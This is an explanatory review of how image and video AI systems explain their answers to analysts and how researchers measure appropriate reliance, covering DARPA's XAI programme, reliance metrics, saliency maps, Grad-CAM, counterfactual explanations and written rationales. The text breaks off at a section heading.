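# Explaining AI answers about images and video to analysts: trust and appropriate reliance

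## What analysts ask of image and video AI, and what appropriate reliance means

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a person supplies a photograph of a car park and asks whether there is a white van near the gate, and the system answers yes or no. Classification is the task of sorting an image or a stretch of video into a category. A system might label a clip from an overhead camera "loading activity", for instance. Many systems of both kinds explain their results with a highlighted region of the picture, a sentence of reasons or a list of the video segments that most affected the result. Developers add these explanations in the hope that users will accept the result when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers test whether users do so through experiments, and the findings depend a good deal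 on how they define and measure reliance.

The two tasks differ little. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) turned existing object labels into questions about satellite images. One question asks whether any aircraft are visible, yes or no. Another asks how many there are and offers four ranges: 0, 1–2, 3–9, or more than 9. A system that answers such questions is sorting images into two or four categories, though to the user it feels like asking a question and getting an answer.

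### The analyst and the volume of material

An analyst reviews images, video or other media to reach a judgement that others will act on. The usual example in this literature is a military intelligence analyst who reports what vehicles are doing at a depot. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, employs many analysts and is trying to prepare them for AI. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) listed AI trust and expertise in the workforce among the agency's priorities. *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the agency now looks for AI skills in recruits and gives its existing staff new training.

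Analysts cannot check everything by eye. One camera that records day and night produces 168 hours of video a week, more than four people working 40-hour weeks could watch in real time. Collections of still images can also be too large. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026) lists a research dataset, HRVQA, with 53,512 overhead images and 1,070,240 questions and answers. At ten seconds a question, one person would need almost 3,000 hours to go through it, or about a year and a half of full-time work. An analyst with a collection of that size has to let software choose what to look at first.

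### How DARPA framed the problem

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, took this situation as one of two starting points for its Explainable AI programme of 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for prospective bidders, describes an analyst looking for items of interest in massive multimedia collections. The system classifies the material, recommends items and explains why it picked each one. The analyst decides which recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. The example on the slide was labelled "Two trucks performing a loading activity".

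Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* why analysts need reasons as well as labels. The algorithms often raise false alarms, and their accuracy can fall as new data drift away from the data they learned from. The analyst also has to judge whether an item supports or contradicts a hypothesis, and a label alone does not settle that. If the system labels a clip "loading" because two trucks are standing back to back, an analyst who knows this can look for someone moving cargo. However, this account leaves out activity that the system misses. When the system overlooks a loading activity, it produces no recommendation and therefore no explanation, and the analyst will find the activity only by looking through material that the system did not select.

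Eleven teams built systems that paired an explainable model with an interface for showing its explanations. Five teams worked only on data analytics, three worked only on autonomy (where the user directs drones or other self-directed machines), and three worked on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The work began with an 18-month phase of demonstrations, followed by a 30-month phase of comparative evaluations.

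The teams took three technical approaches. Some modified neural networks to learn features a person could recognise. Others used models with a more readable structure. Still others left the original model unchanged, experimented with its inputs and outputs, and fitted a simpler model to the results.

Gunning (2017) named visual question answering (VQA) and activity recognition as candidate test problems for the analytics side in a progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. SRI International's team worked on questions about photographs and films. Raytheon BBN's team began with VQA on still images and planned to move on to video. A team led from the University of Texas at Dallas inferred activities from footage of laboratory work and cooking. Cooking videos are an unusual substitute for surveillance footage, but researchers could share them, and the activities in them have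 agreed names.

Gunning and Aha held that an explanation must be judged by how it helps people, which requires experiments with users. Their framework covered the user's satisfaction with the explanation, the user's mental model (a working idea of what the system can do and where it fails), task performance, and appropriate trust. The evaluation plan compared systems with full, partial and no explanations, along with a conventional system as a baseline. The framework was based on a causal chain in which a good explanation improves the mental model, and a better mental model leads to better decisions and better-placed trust. Any link in this chain can fail, so a user may find an explanation clear and satisfying but still accept wrong recommendations.

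### From fixed answers to vision-language models

When the programme began, most VQA models chose from a fixed list, typically a few thousand answers that were common in their training data. They scored every answer and returned the highest-scoring one. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, now do most VQA. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term VLM to an intermediate design, the dual encoder, which converts the image and each candidate text into numbers separately and picks the best match, so somebody still has to supply the candidates. An autoregressive VLM reads the image and the question together and writes its answer piece by piece, so it can answer questions nobody listed in advance and can write out reasons in the same way.

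Current models are far more accurate than those of 2017, but they still make mistakes often enough to matter. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a set of image questions from 30 academic disciplines, in late November 2026. Each scored 89 per cent, which means getting about one question in nine wrong. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a separate ranking, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64 per cent in September. Specialised images are harder. The top score on Chartography, a test of professional charts listed alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, is 71.6 per cent.

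Accuracy also varies with the kind of question. *RRS-10K* (2026), a July benchmark of rare overhead imagery, covered models up to the generation of GPT-5.4. The best of them correctly answered about 87 per cent of questions on whether an object was present, but only 64 per cent of counting questions. In *USAI-Quant* (2026), which tests quantities in overhead images of built-up areas, overall accuracy stayed below 50 per cent even with multiple-choice answers. Newer models also have specific weaknesses. In *MarrBench* (2026), which covers classic vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 65.2 points out of 100. On one item, a circuit board with two defects, Gemini marked both, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder bridge but missed a thin trace. Their answers contained no false alarm that might have alerted an analyst to the omission.

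People are an imperfect check on AI answers about images. Kang and colleagues gave 153 participants 960 image-question pairs from ten benchmarks and tested 20 models on the same items. Even when online participants read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image, they chose the right one of two options only 81.0 per cent of the time, and six of the models did better. But people and models often got different items wrong. Each model was right on between 32 and 71 items that most participants got wrong, and on many other items most participants were right and a model was wrong. A person and a model together could therefore do better than either alone, if the person can tell which answer to keep.

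### Trust is an attitude, reliance an action

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the user does with a recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and reliance as whether people act on the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

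Trust ratings only loosely predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and belief correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Participants who made more use of the explanations tended to report relying on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These correlations don't show whether reading explanations increases trust or whether people who already trust the system read more explanations. The results are still a reason to be wary of any study that measures only trust but draws conclusions about decisions.

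Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. This assumes the user has some way to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn, from random errors, which do not. If every error were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to always follow a system that is more accurate than the user on average and never follow one that is less accurate. Explanations can improve on that policy only where they, or the image itself, give some sign that a particular answer is wrong.

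### Counting the errors

Acceptance and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation yields the right answer, so the user's correct answers fall from 82 to 80 even though acceptances rise from 90 to 96.

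| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 90 | 96 |
| Final answers right | 76 + 6 = 82 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Wrong ones accepted, as a share of all 100 | 14% | 18% |
| Wrong ones accepted, as a share of the 20 wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Right ones rejected, as a share of all 100 | 4% | 2% |
| Right ones rejected, as a share of the 80 right | 5% | 2.5% |

The user's final score equals the system's score, plus the wrong recommendations the user rejects, minus the right ones the user rejects. Without explanations that is 80 + 6 − 4 = 82, slightly better than the system alone. With explanations it is 80 + 2 − 2 = 80, the same as accepting every recommendation. A researcher who measured only acceptance would have called the explanations a success because users accepted six more recommendations, but four of those six were wrong.

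The table also shows why figures from different papers are hard to compare. Measured as a share of all 100 cases, over-reliance rises from 14 to 18 per cent, which looks modest, but as a share of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, it rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Researchers use both kinds of measure. According to Schemmer and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) looked only at reliance on incorrect advice, whereas Wang and Yin (2021) defined appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks in which participants used a correct prediction or declined a wrong one. A rate over all cases also depends on how often the system errs. If a user accepts 70 per cent of wrong recommendations from a system that is right 95 times in 100, over-reliance is 3.5 per cent of all cases rather than 14, although the user is no better at spotting errors.

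Neither total reveals whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A user who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been persuaded by it, or may have held the same wrong view already. To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues have the user answer first, see the recommendation, and then answer again. They compute two measures from the cases where the first answer and the recommendation differ:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to the right recommendation ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the recommendation right.
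- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps a right first answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the recommendation wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. In the worked example, suppose the user's first answers were wrong on 20 of the 80 questions the system got right, and right on 10 of the 20 it got wrong. Suppose also that the user never changes an answer the system agrees with. Without explanations, the user accepts 16 of the 20 corrections and keeps 6 of the 10 right answers that the system contradicts, so RAIR is 80 per cent and RSR is 60 per cent. With explanations, the user accepts 18 corrections and keeps 2 right answers, so RAIR rises to 90 per cent and RSR falls to 20 per cent. The fall in RSR is much larger than any change in the table because RSR excludes the 10 wrong acceptances in each condition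 that were errors the user would have made alone.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use another formula for over-reliance. They divide the number of right first answers that the user changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the number of cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. For the same user, this is 4 of 30 (13 per cent) without explanations and 8 of 30 (27 per cent) with them. They reviewed 22 studies and found no standard measure among them.

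Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The model was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Explanations raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR fell from 72 to 69 per cent, which could be chance. Average trust ratings barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

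Other explanations have moved the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher RAIR than explanations that only marked important features, and lower RSR than no explanation. People accepted more good corrections but also gave up more good answers of their own. The intervals are wide, and the loss in RSR could be anything from 1 to 25 per cent.

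A combined score can hide such a trade-off, because when most of the advice is right, a general push towards accepting it raises the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on adherence did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. The gain therefore does not show that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

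### Four things an experiment can ask people to do

In some experiments, participants see an image and a question, perhaps after studying how the model handled earlier ones, and predict whether it will answer correctly. They do this before seeing its answer. The task tests their mental model of the system, and DARPA's framework listed a version of it under that heading ("What will it do" prediction). Analysts make a similar judgment when they decide which questions to send to the system. Predicting well does not guarantee good decisions later. Someone who knows that a VLM is weak at counting, for example, may still accept a particular count that comes with a persuasive explanation.

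Participants who judge an answer with the image in view can check it themselves, so the explanation has to add something to what they can already see. How much they can check depends on the viewing conditions. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 81.0 to 66.9 per cent when participants saw each image for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. On V*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, participants reached only 60.6 per cent under the most favourable conditions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They could not zoom in, which an analyst normally would. An explanation may therefore be unnecessary for easy images, while for hard ones participants may have no independent way to test it.

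Without the image, participants have only the question, the answer and the explanation. This task helps show how much the explanation alone conveys about whether the answer is right. It is also the task where plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems whether or not it reflects what the model did, is most likely to sway participants, because they can't see when a well-written explanation describes something that isn't in the picture. An analyst who reads a summary of footage without opening the file is in the same position.

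Lastly, participants may have a task of their own, with the AI's recommendation as one input. The hotel-review experiment and the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were of this type. In 20 of those studies, participants answered before and after seeing the advice, which lets researchers calculate RAIR and RSR. In ordinary practice, though, an analyst first sees the clip with the system's label already on it. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder. Deciding with advice is the task closest to an analyst's work, but the participants seldom resemble analysts, and 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. Schemmer and colleagues paid their participants 12 cents for each correct decision, so every error lost them the same amount. An analyst's errors rarely have such equal consequences, since a false alarm may waste an hour and a wrongly dismissed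 recommendation may mean that nobody looks at the depot again.

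## Explanations that point to parts of an image

Many answers about images come with a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the parts of the image that a method scores as important to the output. Red typically marks high scores and blue marks low ones. Two maps can look alike but mean different things. One may show weights that the model used to reach the answer, while another estimates how the answer's score would change if the picture changed. A user who sees red over a van should therefore draw different conclusions from each map.

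### Attention maps

An attention map is a saliency map drawn from the weights a model itself gives to image regions. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) describes a VQA model that computes such weights, which SRI International's team later adapted for experiments on explanation. One network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 2,048 numbers, called features. A second network reads the question and condenses it into 1,024 numbers. A small scoring network combines the question with each cell and gives the cell a score. The model converts the 196 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each cell's features by its weight and adds up the results to get a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. A classifier uses that list and the question to compute a probability for each of 3,000 common answers.

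In symbols, if φ_l stands for the features of cell l, s for the question and F for the scoring network, the weight α_l and the combined features x are:

α_l = exp F(s, φ_l) ÷ Σ_m exp F(s, φ_m)

x = Σ_l α_l φ_l

A hypothetical example with four regions and two features shows the effect. The question is whether there is a white van in the car park, and the features measure how vehicle-like and how white each region is.

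| Region | Score | Weight | Vehicle-like | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 2 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gate | 1 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tarmac | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sky | −1 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Plain average | | | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Suppose for this question the classifier scores "yes" as 4 × vehicle-like + 2 × white − 2, and always scores "no" as 0. The weighted averages give "yes" a score of about 1.75, which converts to a probability of 85 per cent. Plain averages give it 0.15, or 54 per cent, because the sky and the tarmac dilute the van's values. To draw the attention map, the software stretches the grid of weights over the picture, so the van appears red and the gate faintly coloured.

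The model calculates the weights from the image and the question before the classifier chooses an answer, so the map would be the same whether the answer was "yes" or "no". If the van were pale yellow and the classifier mistook it for white, the red patch would still sit on the van. Because the weights always add up to 1, some region gets the largest share even in a picture with no van.

Attention also accounts for only part of the model's success. When Kazemi and Elqursh replaced the weighted average with a plain one, accuracy on their validation questions fell from about 61 to 58 per cent, so the model could answer nearly as many questions correctly without singling out any region. Their standard model calculates two sets of weights for each question, and a designer who wants to show one map has to merge them or pick one.

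Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, let users change the attention map as well as look at it. After seeing the model's answer, the user paints a new map over the picture. The software multiplies the painted map into the image features, which strengthens the highlighted cells and weakens the rest, and the model answers again. A user who suspects that the model has confused the van with a white wall can paint over the van alone and see whether the answer changes. The grid limits how precise the maps can be, because the model took images of 224 by 224 pixels and each of the 14 by 14 cells covered a block 16 pixels wide.

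### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, draws a separate map for each possible answer and works on models without an attention layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much each feature map contributes to the score of one chosen answer.

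It does this with gradients. The gradient for a cell is the rate at which the answer's score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells of a feature map and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative total to zero:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Here y is the score of the chosen answer before it is converted to a probability, A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of cells, and L is the final saliency map.

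A small example of Grad-CAM uses a grid of four cells and two filters, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to leaves. For the answer "truck", the gradients over the wheel map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5, and those over the leaf map average −0.4. If the wheel map's values are 0, 2, 0 and 1 and the leaf map's are 3, 0, 1 and 1, multiplying each map by its average gradient and adding the results gives −1.2, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.1. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, leaving 0, 1.0, 0 and 0.1, so it highlights the second cell most strongly.

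Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. When they kept them, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and located the target less well. The drawback for an analyst is that the map leaves out evidence against the answer. In the example, leaves in the first cell lowered the score for "truck", but the user sees only a blank corner. A map for a rival answer can show this missing evidence. For one photograph of a ball, Kazemi and Elqursh's model gave "red and white" a 33 per cent probability and "red" 22 per cent. Grad-CAM could draw a separate map for each answer, but both would share the same attention map.

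A simpler way to find important regions is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the model's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this gave very similar maps to Grad-CAM, but it requires running the model once for every patch, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one. Grad-CAM's maps are as coarse as the layer they come from, which was 14 by 14 in the networks tested, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied them by a finer, pixel-level map. For a picture labelled "tiger cat", the combined map showed the stripes and pointed ears, which the coarse map could not.

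The regions are only roughly placed. In a standard localisation test with VGG-16, a common image classifier of the time, the researchers drew a box around the largest bright area of each map. A result counted as an error if either the label or the box was wrong. The error rate was 56.5 per cent, with wrong labels accounting for 30.4 percentage points. This was a good result for 2016, given that the network had never seen a box in training, but someone looking for a small vehicle in a crowded depot would want a more precise map.

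### Turning a map into objects, boxes or a graph

When a coloured blur covers two trucks and a fence, the user has to guess which of them affected the answer. Displays that highlight individual objects reduce the guesswork. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, gave their VQA model a second image network that picks out individual objects, and let the model assign attention weights to those objects as well as to the grid. The display then highlights a whole person or skateboard along its outline. When they did not use object attention, they listed objects and scene types in words, ranked by how close each word was in meaning to the answer and by the probability the image network assigned to it.

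Alipour and colleagues built three displays on top of the attention grid. The first uses boxes that people had drawn around objects in Visual Genome, a public collection of annotated photographs. They averaged the attention weights inside each box and kept the five boxes with the highest averages. Averaging favours small objects. A box of 4 cells with a total weight of 0.2 averages 0.05, and a box of 20 cells with a total of 0.4 averages 0.02, so the smaller object ranks higher with half the attention. The display also always shows five boxes, whether the attention is spread over five objects or falls almost entirely on one.

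The second display is a scene graph, a diagram of objects joined by relations such as "man, holding, racket". The annotators had also recorded these relations. Because a full graph of a busy picture is hard to read, the software keeps only the objects whose boxes have high attention weights. The user can select an object in the graph to see its box in the image. This display is attractive for analysts because a relation such as "worker, carrying, crate" is more relevant to whether a truck is being loaded than a red patch is.

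However, the boxes and relations in both displays came from people who had annotated the photographs. The VQA model supplied only the weights for filtering them, so the graph may correctly record that a man is holding a racket even if the model mistook the racket for a guitar. A new surveillance image has no annotations, so a working system would need another model to detect the objects and their relations, and that model would make its own errors.

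The third display outlines objects, as in Ray and colleagues' system. However, Alipour and colleagues used the object-finding network only to produce this tidier picture. The answer still came from the model with the plain grid, and users could not see that the two came from different networks.

### Swapping regions between images

A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would change the output. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Yash Goyal and other members of the Raytheon BBN team developed in DARPA's programme. It answers questions such as why the model classified the bird in a photograph as an eared grebe rather than a horned grebe. The software takes a second photograph, which the model classifies as a horned grebe. It then looks for a region of the second photograph that moves the classification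 of the first towards horned grebe when pasted over part of it. The user sees both photographs with the two regions marked, and can conclude that the model tells the species apart by the difference between those regions.

The pasting takes place among the model's features rather than in the pixels. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, set out the search in detail. They split the network after its last reduction in resolution, where VGG-16 describes the image as a 7 by 7 grid. Replacing any of the 49 cells of the first image with any of the 49 cells of the second gives 2,401 possible swaps. The software tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats the search until the classification changes. The features of the composite image are:

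f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where I and I′ are the two images, f gives the features of each cell, a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 elsewhere, P rearranges the cells of the second image, and ∘ means multiplying cell by cell. On a collection of 200 bird species, Goyal's method needed 5.5 swaps on average before the classification changed. A display that shows only the first swap therefore often stops short of the change it is meant to explain.

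Goyal's group tested the explanations as a teaching aid. People without expertise in birds practised telling similar species apart and saw feedback when they chose wrongly. They then classified new photographs from memory. Mean accuracy was 78.77 per cent for participants whose feedback included counterfactual explanations, 74.29 per cent for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.09 per cent for those who saw no explanation. The final test measured learning rather than reliance, because participants had no AI recommendation to accept or reject. The result suggests that such explanations could help train analysts to distinguish, for example, similar aircraft, but it gives no evidence that they would help anyone catch a classifier's mistake.

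People learn little from a swap that replaces a wing with a head. The original method often made such swaps because it selected them only by their effect on the classification. Vandenhende and colleagues added a second network that scores how likely two cells are to show the same body part, and let the search use several photographs of the other species. The average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The share that matched the same part rose from 8 to 35 per cent, so most swaps still lacked a clear match.

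They ran their own teaching test with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species, whose names they hid. The workers studied ten pairs of photographs with everything blurred except the chosen regions, then classified ten birds. Accuracy was 80.5 per cent with the new method and 76.7 per cent with Goyal's. On photographs selected because the new method matched body parts much better than the old one, the figures were 82.1 and 64.3 per cent. That selection deliberately exaggerates the typical advantage, but the result is convincing evidence that mismatched parts get in the way of learning.

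Researchers are still refining the approach. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) notes that the second image can come straight from an existing dataset and that the method suits classes that differ only in small areas. Both conditions hold for an archive of labelled vehicle photographs. It is less clear how to apply the method to a VLM that writes its own answers, because there is no fixed list of classes from which to choose the alternative.

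### Explaining by example

Another approach shows the user whole training images that the system treats as similar to the new one. The software stores the features that one of the model's later layers produces for every training image. When a new image arrives, the software compares its features with the stored ones and displays the closest training images with their labels. If the system labels a clip "loading activity" and the five nearest training clips include three of loading and two of trucks parked for the night, the analyst has a reason to look again. A large distance to even the nearest example is also a warning, because the training data probably contained nothing much like this scene.

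The examples don't show which features made the images similar. Two clips may match because both contain a forklift or because both were filmed in fog. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, a catalogue of tools from DARPA's programme, lists a method, Similarity Based Saliency Maps, that alters parts of an image and measures how its distance from another image changes. The analyst could then see whether the forklift or the fog accounts for the match.

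Ray and colleagues tried a method close to explanation by example, but with questions instead of images. They retrieved five questions similar in meaning to the user's and had the VQA model answer those about the same picture too. If the model answers "skateboarder" when asked what is in the image but says that the person is holding a surfboard, something is wrong. They tested the method in a game where online workers asked the model questions to work out which of five similar images it had secretly picked. Players won 71.5 per cent of games with the related answers and 64.5 per cent without them. Winning depends on asking good questions as well as knowing which answers to trust, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to better reliance.

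Developers of the leading VLMs do not release their training images, so outside users cannot get the standard form of this explanation. An organisation can still retrieve similar images from its own labelled archive. The analyst could use these for comparison, but they would not show what the VLM learned from.

### Carrying older maps over to current models

Current VLMs also contain attention weights, but far too many to display. They use transformers, networks in which each position in the input draws information from other positions. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude receives an image as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, up to 4,784 in recent versions. Each layer calculates its own weights, usually in several sets called heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have 1,024 sets for every word it wrote, and someone would have to decide which to show or how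 to combine them.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts an older method, iGOS++, which alters the image and measures how the output changes. It searches for a small, smooth region where blurring only that region makes the answer much less probable, and restoring only that region in a fully blurred image makes the answer probable again. Many words in a VLM's answer follow from grammar. In "the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", for example, "was" and "by" are about as probable when the picture is blurred. The researchers therefore compare each word's probability with and without the picture, keep only the words that depend on the picture, and draw a single map for those words.

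The tests covered three open models released in 2023 and 2024. Grad-CAM worked on all three but did less well than the adapted iGOS++ method. One measure records how much of the answer's score remains as the software removes the highlighted parts of the image, so lower is better. For LLaVA-1.5 on a set of hard image pairs, Grad-CAM scored 0.68 and the adapted method 0.37. When the software instead added the highlighted parts to a blurred image, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.44 and the adapted method 0.81. iGOS++ has a built-in advantage on these measures because they closely resemble what it optimises.

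The same comparison with blurred images showed that some answers barely depended on the picture. Maps for these answers will still highlight something. For LLaVA-1.5, blurring the whole image lowered the answer's probability by less than 30 per cent in a quarter of the cases from that set. For Cambrian, a newer model, the share was only 3 per cent. Xing and colleagues also found correct answers with irrelevant regions highlighted and wrong answers with the right region highlighted, so users can't accept an answer just because the highlighted region looks relevant.

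These methods need gradients from inside the model, so outside researchers can apply them to models with downloadable weights but not to Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose users receive only the output.

### Boxes and points that the model writes

Those users can get a location written out by the model. In August 2024, Willison (2024) noted that Gemini could return the coordinates of a box around an object, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could not, though Claude can now. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes how a VLM does this without a separate object detector. The model writes the four coordinates as text between markers, just as it writes any other words. The user's software then reads the numbers and draws the box.

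Companies use different conventions for coordinates. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* specifies that Gemini gives the vertical coordinate first, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, for both still images and video frames. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude returns positions in pixels, measured on the image after the service has shrunk it to fit the model's limits. A frame 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 2,576 even for the highest-resolution models. If the software draws the coordinates on the original without rescaling them, an object at the right-hand edge gets a box about two-thirds of the way across. An analyst would probably blame the model and might reject a correct answer. Even when scaled correctly, Claude's locations are approximate, according to Anthropic, which advises developers to check them.

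A box that a model writes is a separate output from its answer, and either can be wrong when the other is right. Some systems add the boxes afterwards. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) presents a system that judges whether an image supports a written claim and gives a reason. A language model then extracts a short phrase from the reason, and a separate detector draws boxes around whatever in the image matches the phrase. The boxes cannot change the judgement, but they can save an analyst time by showing where to look to check the stated reason.

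Other developers have tried to make locations in the image part of the model's reasoning. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to insert points or boxes into its written reasoning whenever it mentioned an object. During training, they rewarded it for marking the right objects as well as for answering correctly. The trained model did better than the same model with ordinary written reasoning on two counting tests and four tests of spatial relations.

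Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, found that writing coordinates helped only with counting. They used a different base model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and rewrote some of Zhang and colleagues' training examples to shorten the reasoning. Writing coordinates raised accuracy on one counting test from 29 to 33 per cent. It made no measurable difference on tests of fine detail, and after the final stage of training it lowered accuracy on several of the spatial tests. Their explanation is that coordinates help when words can't identify an object, such as the 23rd of 60 similar crates, but aren't needed when a phrase like "the red truck by the gate" is enough. The researchers also tested whether the coordinates affect the answer by randomising all of them, and several open models kept almost the same accuracy outside counting.

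Points are also most useful to the person checking an answer when the task is counting. A reader given only the answer "41 vehicles" must count again to check it. If the model also marks each vehicle it counted with a dot, the reader can see at a glance whether any vehicle has two dots or none. Models vary widely in how well they place these points. In Yan and colleagues' BrickVision test, the objects are unlabelled and irregularly positioned, and models must answer by pointing. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5.

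Some systems also let the model request a closer view. Anthropic has published instructions for a zoom tool that lets the model select a region, which the software crops from the full-resolution original and returns enlarged. The tool more than doubled Claude's accuracy on a chart-reading test. The list of crops can also serve as a limited explanation, because it records which parts of the image the model received in detail. If an answer concerns a number plate and none of the crops includes it, the analyst knows that the model either read the plate from the shrunken image or didn't read it at all.

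## Explanations in words

A rationale is an explanation in words that accompanies an answer. It can give some reasons that a highlighted region can't. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that answers that the weather in a photograph is not cloudy. The rationale "because the sky is clear blue" states the reason, which a user would have to guess from a map with patches of sky in red. The paper also includes a case where the map was more informative than the rationale. Asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the model wrote only that he was riding a wave.

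A fluent rationale reads like an account of how the system reached its answer, even if the system wrote it afterwards. Whether the rationale could have influenced the answer depends on the order in which the system produced them. An example from *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate the possible orders. It pairs a photograph of orange vehicles near aircraft at an airport with the question "What are the orange vehicles for?" and the options police, shuttle, passengers and air traffic. The correct answer is air traffic.

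### Answer first, rationale afterwards

Park and colleagues' model, PJ-X (short for Pointing and Justification), has two networks. For the airport photograph, the answering network would combine the image with the question and pick one of 3,000 common answers, such as "shuttle". The explanation network would then receive the image, the question and that answer, produce its own attention map, and write a sentence one word at a time. If the answering network had picked "police" instead, the explanation network would have had to write a justification for "police".

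The system has already chosen its answer when it generates the rationale, so the rationale can't have affected that choice. The two networks may not even use the same parts of the picture. Park's group acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), that the text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process". Similarly, when a user gets an answer from a current VLM and then asks why, the model writes its justification with that answer already in its input.

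### Answer and rationale in one string

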